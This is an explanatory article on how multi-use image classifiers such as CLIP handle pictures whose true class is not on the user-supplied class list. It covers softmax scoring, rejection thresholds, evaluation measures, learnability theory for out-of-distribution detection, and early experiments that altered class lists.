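# Using a multi-use classifier in unfamiliar settings: the risks, and how it can reject inputs it has no class for

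## Multi-use classifiers and inputs outside the class list

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a set of possible labels: "cat" or "dog", say, or "healthy" or "diseased". With an ordinary classifier the developer settles the labels before training, and nobody can change them later without training the model again. A multi-use classifier removes that limit. It is a single trained model whose classes the user names at run time, usually by typing them in as words, so the same model can sort pet photographs today and machine parts tomorrow. The set of classes the user supplies for a task is the class list. (Research papers also call it the query set or the label set.)

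A multi-use classifier will eventually receive an unlisted input, a picture whose true class is not on its list. Unless it has a way to refuse, it returns a listed class anyway. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) calls this an open-set error. In the paper's tests of six models, roughly half of the answers were open-set errors at a setting that kept 95% of the correct ones.

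### From fixed classes to named ones

A fixed-class classifier ends in a layer that holds one row of numbers, called weights, for each class. A model trained on the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1,000 rows. To add a class, a developer has to gather labelled pictures of it and train the model again.

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, uses text descriptions to define its classes. Its developers trained it on images and text together so that it can compare a picture with a description. Most research on unlisted inputs for this kind of model uses CLIP, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, a 2024 survey by Miyai, Yang and colleagues.

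Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe how they built CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, from -1 to 1. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both networks to raise the similarity between every picture and its own text, and to lower the similarity of all the mismatched pairings in the batch.

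After that, the text encoder can turn any class name into an embedding, which serves as the missing row of weights. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures, matching ResNet-50, a standard fixed-class model that was trained on them.

Radford and colleagues point out that each training step amounts to a classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each. The right text was always in the batch, so "none of these" was never the correct answer for any training picture. The objective only compared each picture's own text with the other texts in the batch. It would be a little surprising if this training alone had produced a good detector of inputs outside the class list.

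### How CLIP scores a picture

Classification with CLIP takes five steps:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding.
2. The text encoder does the same for each class name, normally inside a template such as "A photo of a dog."
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each text.
4. It multiplies every similarity by a scaling factor and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one. A class's share of that total is its softmax score.
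5. It returns the class with the largest score.

Step 2 uses a template because internet captions are rarely a single word, and because single words can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for the crane that is a machine and another for the bird. Radford and colleagues found that the plain photo template alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%.

The scaling factor in step 4 matters more for unlisted inputs. CLIP learned it during training, with a cap of 100, and the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* gives the value in the released model as 100. Writing *s* for a class's cosine similarity, *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) sets out the calculation like this:

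softmax score of class *k* = exp(100 × *s*ₖ) / [exp(100 × *s*₁) + exp(100 × *s*₂) + … ]

Now suppose a user lists three classes, dog, cat and rabbit, and the picture shows a fox. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Listed class | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Size relative to "dog" | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.22 | 22 | 1 | 0.84 |
| cat | 0.20 | 20 | 0.135 | 0.11 |
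| rabbit | 0.19 | 19 | 0.050 | 0.04 |

The program answers "dog" with a score of about 0.84, and no listed class is right.

The 0.84 measures how much better the picture matches "dog" than "cat" or "rabbit", though most people would read it as "84% sure this is a dog". The softmax depends only on the gaps between similarities, so values of 0.02, 0.00 and -0.01 would give the same 0.84, even if the picture had almost nothing in common with any of the three descriptions. The scaling factor of 100 then magnifies small gaps, so a lead of 0.01 in similarity makes one class's score about 2.7 times another's. Without this factor, the fox would get a top score of 0.34, barely above an even three-way split. If the user lists only one class, its score is 1.0 for every picture.

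Sample output on OpenAI's code page shows the same thing. The classifier scores one small image against the 100 class names of a standard test collection and gives "snake" 65.31%, "turtle" 12.29% and "sweet pepper" 3.83%. If "snake" were removed from the list, its share would be divided among the other 99 classes in proportion to their scores. "Turtle" would rise to about 35% and become the answer, even though the image was the same.

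The forced choice comes from picking the largest score in step 5, not from the softmax. SigLIP, a later model that Miller and colleagues also tested, scores each class separately and doesn't require the scores to sum to one, but picking the largest still always yields a listed class. Radford and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they introduced CLIP, writing that it is "limited to choosing from only those concepts" the user has supplied. They contrast this with image captioning, where a model can produce words nobody listed. Multimodal chat models, which take images and written instructions and reply in free text, can also do this, but they face a version of the same problem when an input falls outside the scope set by the user's prompt, as Wang and Nalisnick (2025) describe in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*

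### What can change in a new setting

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. There are several kinds, and they call for different responses. Below, *x* is the input and *y* is its class.

Inputs can change in appearance while the classes stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night, and also mentions fog and cameras that have started to blur. A stop sign still belongs to the same class in these conditions. Researchers call this covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes, but the right label for a given input, p(*y*|*x*), does not.

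Changes in appearance may still matter for a model trained on 400 million pictures, because broad training data helps with the kinds of picture it covers, and a user usually has no way to check what those are. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such varied data could cover most of what a user will present, which would make changes in appearance a secondary concern. Radford and colleagues had already tested that idea on CLIP and called it "a naive assumption". CLIP got 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST right, but a very simple statistical model working on raw pixels did better. When they searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no pictures resembling those digits.

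Semantic shift occurs when new classes appear. For example, a car with a traffic-sign reader built for the European market may encounter a Chinese sign. If the classifier's list has no class for that sign, any class it picks will be wrong, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should not make a prediction.

A detector that flags everything unusual would reject the Chinese sign, but it would also reject an ordinary stop sign in the dark, which the owner of the night-time camera wants the classifier to recognise. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from outside the data or classes a model is meant to handle. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for this task, describes the ideal system as one that copes with changes in appearance while still detecting new classes. Many earlier tests could not show whether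 a method did this. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) notes that standard large-scale benchmarks often changed the look of the pictures and the classes at the same time, so a method could score well by reacting to either one.

Classes can become more or less common after a classifier is trained. This is called label shift if the inputs within each class still look the same, so p(*y*) changes but p(*x*|*y*) doesn't. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model trained in August to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using data in which 0.1% of patients have it. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but it is much more common. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true January rate is above 5%,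 because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will lean towards "healthy" in doubtful cases.

That lean can be large. If the true rate in January is exactly 5% and the model's scores were accurate in August, the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray have risen about 53-fold, from 0.001/0.999 in August to 0.05/0.95 in January. An X-ray correctly scored at 10% in August should therefore score about 85% in January.

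The correction is harder with CLIP because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each class appeared in its training data. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that two versions of CLIP over-predict some breeds and under-predict others on a set of pet photographs in which every breed is equally common. Adjusting the predictions to fit an estimate of the local class frequencies raised accuracy by 4.8% on average across image collections. Han and colleagues estimate the frequencies from the incoming pictures as they arrive. Neither method helps with the fox, because both only move predictions among the classes on the list. Lipton and colleagues state that their method requires every class that occurs in use to have occurred in training.

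Editing a multi-use classifier's class list can turn familiar inputs into ones it has no class for. Suppose a farmer uses one to count animals at a gate, and deletes "horse" from the list after selling the horses. The neighbour's horses look the same and wander through as often as before, but they are now unlisted inputs, and the program will count each one as a cow or a sheep. With a fixed-class model, this change would have required retraining, but here the farmer only had to edit a line of text.

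This possibility has changed what "out-of-distribution" means. For a fixed-class model, it meant that an input did not resemble the training data. Miller and colleagues defined it by the query set instead of the training set, and Miyai and colleagues define the task for CLIP as finding inputs that belong to none of the class texts the user provided. Under that definition, it doesn't matter what the training data contains. CLIP's 400 million training pictures surely include many horses, but the horse at the gate is still out-of-distribution because the user listed no class for it.

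Papers on this subject use different names for the arrival of a new class. Hodge and colleagues call it "label shift", and Wang and Nalisnick call it "concept shift". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, puts it under covariate shift, together with its example of a model trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of them. It is safer to look at what a paper changed in its experiments than to rely on the term in its title.

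### Rejection and how researchers measure it

Rejection means declining to assign a class to an input and passing it to a fallback, such as a person or a cautious default action. The usual method is to compute a rejection score for every input and compare it with a threshold. Inputs that score below the threshold go to the fallback, and the rest get a class. Despite the name, a high rejection score means the input is not rejected. The top softmax score can serve as the rejection score. The fox above is classified as a dog if the threshold is 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.9 sends it to the fallback, along with every real dog that scores below 0.9.

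Radford and colleagues ran a small experiment with people that shows how refusing to answer can raise accuracy on the remaining inputs. Five volunteers sorted 3,669 photographs into 37 breeds of cat and dog, with no examples to look at, and could answer "I don't know". Their accuracy was 54% over all the photographs and 70% over the ones where they named a breed. CLIP scored 93.5% on both measures because it had no option to refuse. All the photographs showed a listed breed, so the experiment covers doubt between listed classes and doesn't test whether people would reject an animal outside the list, such as a fox.

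Two measures of rejection scores are common. One is FPR95, the share of unlisted inputs that the system wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of listed ones, so lower is better. For example, a test might use 20 pictures of listed classes and 10 of unlisted ones, with the threshold set so that the system accepts 19 of the 20 listed pictures. If it also accepts 6 of the 10 unlisted pictures, FPR95 is 60%. The letters stand for "false positive rate", where "positive" means accepted as listed.

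AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen listed input scores above a randomly chosen unlisted one. The 20 and 10 pictures make 200 pairs, and if the listed picture has the higher score in 160 of them, AUROC is 0.80. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but a working system has to use a particular threshold, and a method with a decent AUROC can still have a high FPR95, as in this example.

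Neither measure accounts for how many unlisted inputs arrive, which is the reason Miller and colleagues give for preferring precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a system with an FPR95 of 60% receives 1,000 pictures. If 10 are unlisted, it accepts 6 of those along with about 940 listed ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 accepted pictures is unlisted. If 500 are unlisted, it accepts 300 of them along with 475 listed ones, so nearly 4 in 10 accepted pictures are unlisted. Somebody moving a classifier to an unfamiliar place usually doesn't know what share of its inputs will be unlisted.

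In their basic form, the two measures also don't account for whether the program labels an accepted picture of a listed class correctly. If it accepts a picture of a dog and labels it "cat", that still counts as a success in the rejection score. Miller and colleagues avoid this by treating only correctly classified pictures as ones the program should accept.

### OpenAI's warning about deployment

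OpenAI released CLIP for research. CLIP's *Model Card*, which describes the model's intended uses, lists any deployed use as out of scope, whether commercial or not. OpenAI said its safety assessment had shown a strong need for testing on each specific task, "especially given the variability of CLIP's performance with different class taxonomies" (class lists). It also advised against more limited uses, such as image search in a constrained environment, unless the user had first tested the model thoroughly in the same domain with a "specific, fixed class taxonomy".

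Following that advice literally turns CLIP back into a fixed-class classifier. Anyone who tests one class list and then edits it is again using the model in untested conditions, but being able to edit the list is the main reason to choose a multi-use classifier. Radford and colleagues had warned that "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result." Their example was a user who gives the model pictures from a department store and asks it to pick out shoplifters.

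The card describes the dangers OpenAI saw in its own product, but it gives no error rate for unlisted inputs, so it can't be used to estimate how large the danger is. The warning does not seem to have deterred many people. In August 2026, the model's download page showed about 6.4 million downloads in the previous month, which is a lot for a five-year-old research model, although downloads are a poor guide to deployments because one automated test can fetch the same file hundreds of times. The Hugging Face page for PLIP, a later CLIP-based model for pathology images, repeats the wording of OpenAI's warning about deployment.

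## Theory: when to refuse an answer, and what cannot be guaranteed

A classifier that gives a picture of a fox a score of 0.84 for "dog" will be wrong if it answers "dog", but nobody knows that when the picture arrives. Whether it should answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a refusal would do. The usual reference for this rule is C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

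### Chow's rule and the missing probability

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and a refusal costs *c*, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the most probable class has probability *p*, then naming that class is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, which is also its expected cost. A refusal costs *c* whatever the picture shows. Answering is therefore cheaper when

1 − *p* < *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *c*.

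With *c* = 0.2, five refusals are as bad as one error and the threshold is 0.8. The fox's score of 0.84 is above the threshold, so the classifier answers, because the apparent expected loss is 0.16 for answering and 0.2 for refusing.

*p* has to be the true probability that the answer is right, but a softmax score is at best the probability of "dog" for a picture that belongs to some class on the list. If *u* is the chance that the picture belongs to no listed class, the true probability of "dog" is (1 − *u*) × 0.84, because every listed answer is wrong for such a picture. This exceeds 0.8 only if *u* is below 1 − 0.8/0.84, or about 5%.

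The same calculation for other scores, still with *c* = 0.2, gives these limits:

| Softmax score | Answering pays only if *u* is below |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | 4.8% |
| 0.90 | 11.1% |
| 0.95 | 15.8% |
| 0.99 | 19.2% |
| 1.00 | 20.0% |

Once the chance of an unlisted input passes 20%, no softmax score is high enough to justify an answer. The limits also assume that accepting an unlisted input, such as labelling a fox "dog", is as bad as an ordinary mix-up, such as labelling a cat "dog". If it is five times as bad, the limit for a score of 0.84 falls from 4.8% to about 0.8%.

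*u* depends on how common unlisted inputs are and how often they get scores like this one. Suppose one input in ten is unlisted. If unlisted inputs get scores near 0.84 just as often as listed ones do, *u* is 10% and the program should refuse. If they get such scores only a fifth as often, *u* is about 2% and it should answer. The softmax calculation uses neither quantity. It divides a total of one among the listed classes and leaves no share for unlisted inputs.

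### Errors and coverage

Chow's rule needs a cost for refusals, and many users would find it hard to name one. Selective classification describes the same choice as a trade-off between how often a system answers and how often its answers are wrong. It treats the system as a pair: a classifier *f* that picks a class, and a selector *g* that equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it refuses. Writing E for the average over inputs, the two quantities are

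coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) × *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)]

Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer. If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The five volunteers who sorted pet photographs were right on 54% of all the photographs and 70% of the ones they answered, which implies a coverage of roughly 77% and a selective risk of 30%.

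Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the scores rank inputs well. As the threshold rises, each additional refusal is more likely to discard a correct answer. If the scores are accurate probabilities, answers scored at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, so refusing 100 of them removes 20 errors and 80 correct answers. Refusing 100 answers scored at 0.95 removes 5 errors and 95 correct answers.

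A developer can measure both quantities on labelled test pictures and pick a threshold that keeps selective risk below, say, 5%. That limit holds only if later inputs resemble the test pictures. Suppose the system answers 800 of 1,000 listed inputs and gets 40 wrong, a selective risk of 5%. Then 200 unlisted inputs arrive, and the system accepts half of them. Every one of those 100 answers is wrong, so 140 of its 900 answers are now wrong and selective risk has risen to almost 16%. Coverage has fallen only from 80% to 75%, so someone monitoring the refusal rate might not notice the problem.

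### Open-space risk

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, tackled the problem from another side. They looked at how much territory a classifier claims for a class. Picture every possible input as a point in space, with the training examples of one class forming a cluster. The open space, *O*, is the region far from those examples. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 wherever the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, and let *S* be a ball large enough to hold both the training examples and the open space that the classifier labels as the class. Open-space risk is then

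R_O(*f*) = ∫_O *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫_S *f*(*x*) d*x*

The open space risk R_O(*f*) of a classifier *f* is the fraction of the volume it accepts that lies far from anything it trained on. Scheirer and colleagues proposed choosing the classifier that minimises R_O(*f*) + λ R_E(*f*), where R_E is the ordinary error on training data and λ sets how much weight that error gets.

A classifier with a flat boundary does very badly by this measure. It accepts everything on one side of the boundary, however far away, so nearly all of the accepted volume is open space. Scheirer and colleagues added a second boundary parallel to the first and accepted only the slab between them. This helps, but the slab still extends without limit in directions parallel to the boundaries.

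CLIP compares embeddings by direction only, so its space is the surface of a sphere and has a finite size. But picking the class with the largest similarity assigns every point on that surface to a listed class. A threshold on the softmax score rejects only the points near the borders between classes. With two listed classes, the score reaches 0.9 when one cosine similarity exceeds the other by about 0.022, even if both are low.

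Open-space risk measures volume, so a developer can compute it without any examples of unlisted inputs, but can't get *u* from it. A region does no harm in use if no picture ever falls in it, however large it is, but a small region next to "dog" can do a lot of harm if all the foxes fall there.

### What a detector can learn from listed examples

A detector might still learn to separate listed from unlisted inputs if it had enough examples of the listed ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* using PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory, the standard mathematical account of when learning from examples works. The training data contain only listed inputs. In use, a share α of the inputs is unlisted, and the learner knows neither α nor what those inputs look like. Detection counts as learnable for a family of situations if the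 error of a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation in the family as the training set grows.

If there is no restriction on how listed and unlisted inputs are distributed, no learning method can be guaranteed to get close to the best classifier available to it. Fang and colleagues prove this for any set of candidate classifiers in which at least two disagree about what to reject. The guarantee fails because some inputs could belong to either a listed or an unlisted class. Suppose "dog" is on the list and "wolf" isn't, and some distant, blurry shapes could be either. Accepting those shapes is better if wolves are rare, and rejecting them is better if wolves are common. The training data contain no wolves in either case, so the learner has to produce the same classifier for both, even though the best choice differs.

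The proof is easier to see on a graph. For any one classifier, the expected error is (1 − α) × (error on listed inputs) + α × (error on unlisted inputs), which is a straight line as α goes from 0 to 1. The lowest error that any classifier could reach at each α forms a curve. This curve is zero at α = 0, where accepting everything is perfect, and at α = 1, where refusing everything is perfect. Between these points it rises above zero because overlap forces some errors. A straight line can't match this curve, so no single classifier can reach the lowest error at every α.

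Fang and colleagues also show that detection can remain unlearnable when no input could be both listed and unlisted, even for families of classifiers simple enough to guarantee success in ordinary supervised learning. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result. It proves that detection is still impossible in general when the classifiers are unrestricted and the learner can use as many examples as the particular situation requires. The proof refutes a conjecture from Fang and colleagues' 2022 paper.

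Intuitively, any finite set of examples leaves gaps. Suppose a learner has a thousand pictures of dogs, none of which shows a greyhound. The pictures are equally consistent with greyhounds being listed and with the greyhound-shaped region belonging to something unlisted, so the learner risks a mistake whether it accepts or refuses inputs from that region. More pictures would settle the matter for greyhounds, but if the listed inputs are varied enough, other gaps remain at every sample size. A learner that refuses everything in the gaps will then refuse a large share of the listed inputs.

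Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every situation without overlap, where α is the share of inputs that are unlisted. If a tenth of the inputs are unlisted, that floor is 9%. A program that accepts everything has an error of 10%, so the best possible guarantee is barely better than having no detector.

Fang and colleagues prove that for ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the result is not useful in practice because the number of possible colour pictures measuring 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits. A rule that accepted only pictures it had already seen would eventually succeed, but it would need a training set too large for anyone to collect.

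The positive results all rest on some assumption about where unlisted inputs can be. The simplest is that no unlisted input lies within a known distance τ of any listed one. A learner can then accept everything within τ of a training example. It will never accept an unlisted input, and it will accept more of the listed ones as it sees more examples. Garov and Chaudhuri work through several such assumptions, asking whether detection is learnable at all under each and whether we could know in advance how many examples would be enough.

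| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable at all? | Can the number of examples be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size τ | Yes | Not in general; yes if the listed inputs fit in a region of known size |
| The density of listed or unlisted inputs changes smoothly, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Not in general; yes if the listed inputs fit in a region of known size |
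| The listed inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the listed inputs have a density | Yes | No |

Smoothness works because it acts like a gap between listed and unlisted inputs. The density of unlisted inputs must be zero wherever listed inputs occur, and if it can only change slowly, few unlisted inputs can lie just outside that region. Convexity, which requires everything between two listed examples to be listed too, fails when most listed inputs sit on the edge of the region. If they lie around the rim of a disc, a polygon drawn through any number of them touches the rim only at its corners, so it misses almost all the rest.

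The need for known constants is a problem for somebody taking a classifier to an unfamiliar place. The user has no way to look up τ, and with a multi-use classifier it changes whenever the list of classes does. If the list includes "horse", the gap may be wide when the other things passing the camera are trucks, but small or absent when they are donkeys. Fang and colleagues say that cases of close resemblance may involve overlap, and that whether detection is feasible there is an open question. A later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the impossibility results from error rates to AUROC and concludes that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

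These theorems don't prove that CLIP can't detect foxes. They concern a learner that has seen only listed examples, whereas CLIP's training pictures surely included many foxes. They also describe the worst case, as if an opponent had chosen the situation after studying the algorithm. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real detectors may do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data are easier than that. They also point out that a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new setting could help a detector, for example by letting it estimate α, one of the two things needed to work out *u*. The theorems do rule out a general guarantee. A vendor who promises reliable rejection in any setting must be relying on an assumption about the unlisted inputs, and the buyer should ask what it is.

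### Doubt between classes and doubt about all of them

A model could contain the information needed to spot inputs that belong to none of its classes, yet have a rejection score that doesn't use it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is usually the case. One common family of scores measures how unsure a classifier is about which class applies, and users take that as evidence about whether any class applies. But a classifier that sorts cats from dogs can be unsure how to label a picture containing both, even though both are among its classes. It can also confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, if the aeroplane happens to share the features it uses to tell cats from dogs.

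Li and colleagues demonstrate the second case with a small network trained only to tell cars from trucks. When they gave it pictures of dogs, it classified many of them as trucks with high confidence. Its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the dogs from the trucks.

The other common family of scores measures distance from the training examples, in the space of features that the network computes just before its final layer. For these, the researchers trained a larger network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy on new pictures of those classes. Dogs, however, landed almost exactly where cats did, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell the two apart. A standard distance score, the Mahalanobis distance, separated dogs from the listed classes with an AUROC of 0.537,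 hardly better than guessing. (That figure is for distance, and it doesn't show how the softmax score would have done.)

Both are toy models with two or three classes, which the researchers picked to make the point. Their tests with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet are better evidence for how often this matters. The researchers selected ImageNet pictures for which people had judged several labels correct. The models were much less certain about these than about other listed pictures, and the uncertainty scores separated them from pictures of unlisted classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite failure appeared with photographs of striped textures, which aren't an ImageNet class. The models were as confident about these as about listed pictures, and the uncertainty scores separated the two about as well as chance. Across 14 models and three collections of unlisted pictures, a threshold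 on the top softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

Li and colleagues then tested the usual fixes. One is to train the model on outside examples and teach it to be unsure about them. This improved the detection of new classes on most of their benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of familiar classes that looked different from the training pictures. For someone who needs a camera to recognise stop signs at night, that loss outweighs the gain.

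Another fix is to add an explicit "anything else" class. The researchers trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then handled bottles and cans well, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. As in the learnability results, the difficulty is that the examples help only if they resemble the unlisted inputs that later arrive.

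A third repair is to measure the model's uncertainty about its parameters, for instance by training several copies and checking where they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as training data are added, because fewer parameter settings remain plausible. With unlimited examples of cats and dogs it would vanish, so it could not be used to flag a picture of an aeroplane. In an experiment with three listed classes, Li and colleagues found that a detector of this type got worse as they added training data.

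An alternative to the classifier is to model the listed inputs directly and refuse anything improbable, but even a perfect model can separate listed from unlisted inputs less well than a wrong one. In an example from Li and colleagues, listed inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unlisted ones come from an equally wide curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the listed inputs ranks numbers by their closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far out on the negative side ranks smaller numbers as more likely to be listed, and its AUROC is about 0.92, the best possible here. The wrong model does better because its centre happens to be on the opposite side of 0 from the unlisted inputs. Somebody who has only the listed inputs can't know which side that is.

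### Whether broad training escapes the argument

Part of this argument depends on narrow training. A model trained only to sort cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what a dog looks like to do its task, but a model trained on hundreds of millions of varied pictures does. Li and colleagues tested how much broad training helps. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains pictures from classes outside the standard 1,000, a threshold on the top softmax score had an FPR95 of 77% for ResNet-50, 69% for a large CLIP model and 56% for the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled pictures. With textures as the unlisted inputs, the three figures were 66%, 54% and 48%. Broad training helps, but these models still accept about half of the unlisted pictures or more.

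Another of their tests suggests why. They trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both listed and unlisted pictures, although a real detector wouldn't have the unlisted ones. For the largest DINOv2 model, even this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, which slightly overstates the result, because a more flexible classifier might have done better with the same features. The small size of the shortfall is more interesting, because it means that most of the information needed to tell listed from unlisted pictures was already in the features. The ordinary detectors left much of it unused because they had no unlisted examples from which to learn which features mattered.

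Detection also depends on what the initial training covers. In a comparison of 54 models, detection on ImageNet-OOD was much better for models whose initial training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. CLIP is probably in a similar position for most everyday objects, since its training data likely includes them even when the user hasn't listed them as classes.

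These results apply only partly to multi-use classifiers. The CLIP models in the 54-model comparison had been trained further on ImageNet's fixed classes, so they no longer took their classes from a user's words. For a model that does, the complaint about missing features seems fairly weak, at least for common things. The complaint about the score still applies in full, because it doesn't depend on training. Even if CLIP has learned a lot about foxes, a softmax over "dog", "cat" and "rabbit" only compares those three. The similarities before the softmax may give some evidence about whether any class fits.

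### When the class list follows the environment

A user who moves a multi-use classifier from place to place will tend to accumulate class lists. In the purely theoretical paper *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, Sekeh and Wisell (2026) study what happens to rejection in that case. They consider a model used in a series of environments, each with its own pictures and class names. The unlisted inputs for one environment are the pictures from the others. For most of their results, the rejection score is the largest cosine similarity between a picture and any class name, without the softmax.

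Sekeh and Wisell's central quantity is the score gap, which is the average top similarity between the current environment's pictures and the current class names, minus the same average for another environment's pictures. If the current pictures average 0.30 and the others average 0.25, the gap is 0.05. They choose a margin η and call the other environment "soft" if the gap is at least η, and "hard" if it is η or less.

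For a soft environment they prove that

AUROC ≥ η² / (η² + *v*),

where *v* is the variance of the top similarity for the current pictures plus its variance for the others. The proof holds for scores with any distribution, and the price is a loose bound. Take a gap and margin of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on each side. The formula guarantees an AUROC of only 0.58. If the scores followed bell curves, the actual figure would be about 0.88.

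The result for hard environments, "Hard OOD cannot be reliably rejected", is weaker than its name suggests. It sets minimum acceptance rates for listed and unlisted pictures and shows that these minimums are close together, but the actual rates could be much further apart. With the averages above and a threshold of 0.20, the theorem guarantees only that the detector accepts at least 12.5% of the listed pictures and at least 6.25% of the unlisted ones, which rules out very little. The definition of "hard" also ignores how spread out the scores are. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.01, a gap of 0.05 between their averages would separate them almost perfectly, yet the environment would still count as hard at a margin of 0.05. The label is meaningful only if the gap is negative, so that unlisted pictures match the class names better on average than listed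 ones do. Sekeh and Wisell prove an upper limit on AUROC for that case.

They also propose a score that uses the previous environment's class names. It adds a softmax term for the old names if the two environments are similar and subtracts it if they aren't. They prove that this score's false-acceptance rate is no higher than that of the standard softmax score at an adjusted threshold, given two main assumptions:

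- Added up across the whole list, a picture has to match the old class names at least as well as the current ones.
- For every unlisted picture, the best current match can exceed the average match only by a limited amount, and the best old match has to stay under a ceiling tied to the best current one.

The first assumption seems hard to meet for a model that has just been moved to a new setting. The theorem also doesn't establish that the new score separates the two groups better, because it compares the scores at different thresholds without accounting for how many listed pictures each one keeps. The accompanying training method needs further assumptions about how the model's gradients behave. Sekeh and Wisell say they haven't verified their assumptions, and they leave experiments to future work.

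Sekeh and Wisell's result about pooling needs none of this. A user might pool class names by keeping those from every past site in one list. They prove that, at a fixed threshold, this can never lower the rate of false acceptances, because the score is the largest similarity to any name on the list, and adding names can't make the largest value smaller. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the fox's best match is "dog" at 0.22, so the program refuses it. If the user then adds names from an earlier site, including "wolf" at 0.26, the program accepts the fox as a wolf. Adding more names can't make the program refuse the fox again. Only a higher threshold can, and it would also reject more of the pictures that belong to a listed class.

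Sekeh and Wisell count any accepted picture from a past environment as a false acceptance, even if the pooled list now contains its correct name. Under Miller and colleagues' definition, a fox is no longer an unlisted input once "fox" is on the list, so accepting it is correct. The arithmetic still applies to all inputs that remain unlisted.

It doesn't apply to the softmax score, because a new name also takes a share of the total. Adding "wolf" to the fox's original list with a similarity of 0.21 would lower the top score from 0.84 to 0.64, so a threshold of 0.8 would catch the error. If the similarity were 0.26, "wolf" would become the answer, with a score of 0.98.

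## Experiments that change the class list or omit the true class

In theory, a multi-use classifier's answer should depend on which other class names are on its list, and if the correct name is removed, the classifier should give a wrong answer, possibly with high confidence. Researchers can test both predictions with ordinary labelled pictures. OpenAI ran some of the earliest such tests on CLIP.

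### Early tests on CLIP

Radford and colleagues hand-captioned 515 images from 12 sequences of outdoor surveillance video. CLIP picked the right caption from at least six options for 91.8% of the images. In a second round, the researchers added at least one wrong caption that was close to the truth, such as "parking lot with red car" when the car was white. Accuracy dropped to 51.1%, and CLIP picked the close caption 40.7% of the time.

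Those last two figures add up to 91.8%, so CLIP seems to have chosen the close captions for pictures it had previously got right. The right caption was on the list in both rounds, so the original 91.8% depended on which wrong captions were listed with it. The exact figures could easily differ for other cameras, since the pictures came from only 12 sequences and many must have looked alike.

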